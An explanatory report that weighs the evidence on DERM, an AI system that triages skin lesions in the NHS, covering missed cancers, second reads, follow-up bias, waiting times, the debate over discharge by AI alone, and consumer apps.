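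DERM scores low on exact diagnoses partly because it is designed to report the most dangerous plausible diagnosis rather than the most likely one. The low score still matters if the label influences the dermatologist who reads it. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest replacing the seven labels with three: malignant, premalignant and benign. This would keep the useful part of the output while removing the exact diagnoses, which are usually wrong.

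DERM missed seven cancers. It labeled four of them benign (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas), and without the second read, those four patients would have been sent home. It labeled the other three, an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas, as actinic keratosis. That label triggers referral, so all three patients got appointments, but a hospital that gave actinic keratoses low priority could have delayed the melanoma's diagnosis considerably.

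The second read therefore found four cancers among 311 lesions, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 3.3%. The reviewers sent 80 lesions to clinic, and dermatologists biopsied 35. That is 20 appointments per cancer, compared with about 110 in Thomas and colleagues' data. The second read looks much more worthwhile here, though with only four cancers the true number of appointments per cancer could be very different.

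The same uncertainty makes a large difference to estimates for the South East rollout, where the company expects to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If that means DERM alone discharges 27,000 people, and 1.3% of them have skin cancer, as in the North West, it would send home about 350 people with cancer each year. In Skin Analytics' own monitoring data, as Stanciuc reports them, DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. At that rate, the number would be about 135. If DERM did as well as version B appeared to, it would probably be below 50. Judging by the North West cases, most of these cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and seldom spread. No published figure gives a firm estimate for melanoma.

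### Patients who do not come back

A second read at least ensures that a person, as well as DERM, assesses the lesion. Once a hospital stops second reads, a cancer that DERM misses is found only if the patient returns.

Incomplete follow-up makes DERM's sensitivity look higher than it is. For example, if 10,000 referred patients include 250 with melanoma, and DERM flags 240 of those and clears ten, its true sensitivity is 96%. If none of the ten has returned when the hospital counts its results, the hospital will know of only the 240 flagged melanomas and report a sensitivity of 100%. If four have returned, it will report 240 out of 244, or 98.4%.

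Thomas and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% "to date" for the whole service because no patient discharged during their study had come back with cancer in the same lesion. They counted a return as a miss only if it came within six months. A patient with a slow-growing melanoma can take longer than that to become concerned, and some patients will move away or go to another hospital. Late returns are also hard to interpret. When a discharged lesion proves to be cancer, the company asks a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert to judge from the old photographs whether the cancer was already there.

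Catching a missed cancer after discharge depends heavily on the patient. NHS England's *Exploring the future* recommends that hospitals text each discharged patient after six months, reminding them to check the lesion and explaining how to be seen again. This should catch some missed cancers, but patients who have been reassured by a hospital may be slower to worry about a change.

Another weakness is that DERM's label can influence the diagnosis used to score it. For most benign lesions, the final diagnosis is the opinion of a dermatologist who has usually seen DERM's label. Thomas and colleagues think this causes little bias because doctors are skeptical of AI. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that doctors will defer to it. If they do, a melanoma that DERM labels benign is more likely to be recorded as benign.

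Hospitals could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of cleared lesions, or by searching cancer registries some years later for everyone DERM discharged. Thomas and colleagues recommend an active search for returning patients and suggest that electronic records could feed a registry automatically. A registry search would also find patients who went elsewhere, which no hospital can do from its own files.

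### The published rule-out figures

The most widely quoted figure in DERM's favor is its negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma, from Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a paper that NHS England commissioned. The figure for dermatologists who saw patients in person was 98.9%. This means that about two in 1,000 lesions that DERM called not melanoma were melanomas, compared with 11 in 1,000 for the dermatologists.

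The comparison is indirect because DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions in NHS use, while the dermatologists' figure comes from a review of other studies, adjusted to the same prevalence. Only 835 of the 33,693 lesions (2.5%) were melanomas, so a program that never diagnosed melanoma would have scored 97.5%. MedicalBrief reports DERM's figure as its accuracy in ruling out cancer, but the original figure covers only melanoma.

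### Time and money

The strongest practical argument for DERM is that dermatologists are scarce. NHS England expects it to discharge about 30% of cases. The company's announcement gives two estimates for the South East, up to a third and up to 40%. In the North West study, 274 of 1,230 lesions (22%) left the pathway before an in-person appointment, and a dermatologist reviewed each proposed discharge.

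Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared public waiting-time data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced DERM, an AI triage system. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, they report no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Waiting times also depend on staffing, the number of referrals and what happens after triage, so DERM may have saved work without shortening waits. Second reads, which most trusts presumably still had at the time, may also have offset much of the saving.

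Much of the benefit may come from the photographs rather than the AI. Skin Analytics has modeled each arrangement using numbers from its Chelsea and Westminster pilot.

| Arrangement | Discharged | Biopsied | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist in person | Not given | 43% | 20 |
| Dermatologist reads images, no AI | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| AI with a second read | 49% | 26% | 5 |
| AI alone for benign labels | 54% | Not given | Not given |

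The company that sells the AI projects, from a single hospital's figures, that having dermatologists read images instead of seeing patients would cut biopsies from 43% to 27%, and that adding the AI would cut them by only one more percentage point. The AI would mainly increase discharges and save dermatologists' time. Dropping the second read would add five percentage points to the discharge rate. These projections suggest that a fair test should compare AI plus image reading with image reading alone.

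NHS England wants hospitals to work with Skin Analytics to record how much dermatology time they use before and after DERM arrives, under NICE's evidence plan. The plan lists the gaps in the evidence and the outcomes to measure, and describes how studies in ordinary NHS care could fill those gaps. NHS England will also set up an independent group to advise on the data. Comparisons with the period before DERM have been difficult until now. Thomas and colleagues could not say whether DERM had changed the number of biopsies or discharges in Birmingham or West Suffolk, because neither hospital had good records from before it began.

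### Arguments for and against autonomous use

Those who favor discharge by AI alone argue that delay can harm patients too, because dermatologists who spend time confirming that lesions are harmless have less time to see the people in the queue who have cancer. In Thomas and colleagues' data, the second reads of version B led to hundreds of hospital reviews and found nothing. NHS England also reports that clinicians it interviewed said DERM had let them see patients who would otherwise have been waiting.

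Earnshaw and colleagues, most of whom work in an NHS dermatology department that uses DERM, think that ending human review may be premature. They accept that the second read finds few extra cancers, but point out that the hospital would not have known about those cancers without it.

Both sides agree that DERM clears few cancers. They disagree about how many extra appointments are justified to find one cancer, and how far to trust a count of zero. Under the weights used earlier, one missed melanoma counted as much as 100 referrals, so the benefit of a second read that found one melanoma for every 110 extra reviews would roughly equal the burden of those reviews, before counting the time spent on the second reads. In the North West, the second read found missed cancers at a higher rate, which strengthens the case for it there, although most of those cancers were less dangerous than melanoma.

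Two surveys of patients may be compatible even though their results seem to conflict. Skin Analytics polled 268 patients at Chelsea and Westminster, and Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI* reports that 62% would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks to see a dermatologist. Earnshaw and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Jutzi and colleagues in which the vast majority wanted AI to assist doctors and only a minority wanted it to work alone. Skin Analytics offered a choice between AI and a long wait, and someone could easily prefer a computer to that wait and still prefer a computer with a doctor to either. Neither survey measured how large a risk of a missed cancer people would accept for a faster result, which a hospital dropping its second read would want to know.

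### Apps with no clinician attached

DERM is used within a service where a doctor has already suspected a problem, a trained person chooses and photographs the lesion, and flagged patients get an appointment. A phone app downloaded at home usually comes with none of this.

Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 such apps, which had an average sensitivity for melanoma of 28% and an average specificity of 81%. An average app would miss 144 of 200 melanomas. A user who got a reassuring answer would have no second reader and no text message six months later. The apps also raise false alarms on about one harmless lesion in five, so they could send many healthy people to their doctors.

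General-purpose chatbots can make the same mistake. In one case from Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each looked at two photographs of an invasive melanoma on an ear, called it a seborrheic keratosis and said the patient could go home. The melanoma was less than 0.8 mm thick, so removing it then would probably have given the patient an excellent chance of a cure.

The two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a Class III device that assesses skin lesions autonomously from a standard smartphone. It has passed a regulatory process that ordinary apps have not. But the NHS results above come from dermoscopic images that trained staff took of lesions a doctor had referred, so we can't tell from them how well a system will do on ordinary phone photographs or on lesions no doctor has already examined.
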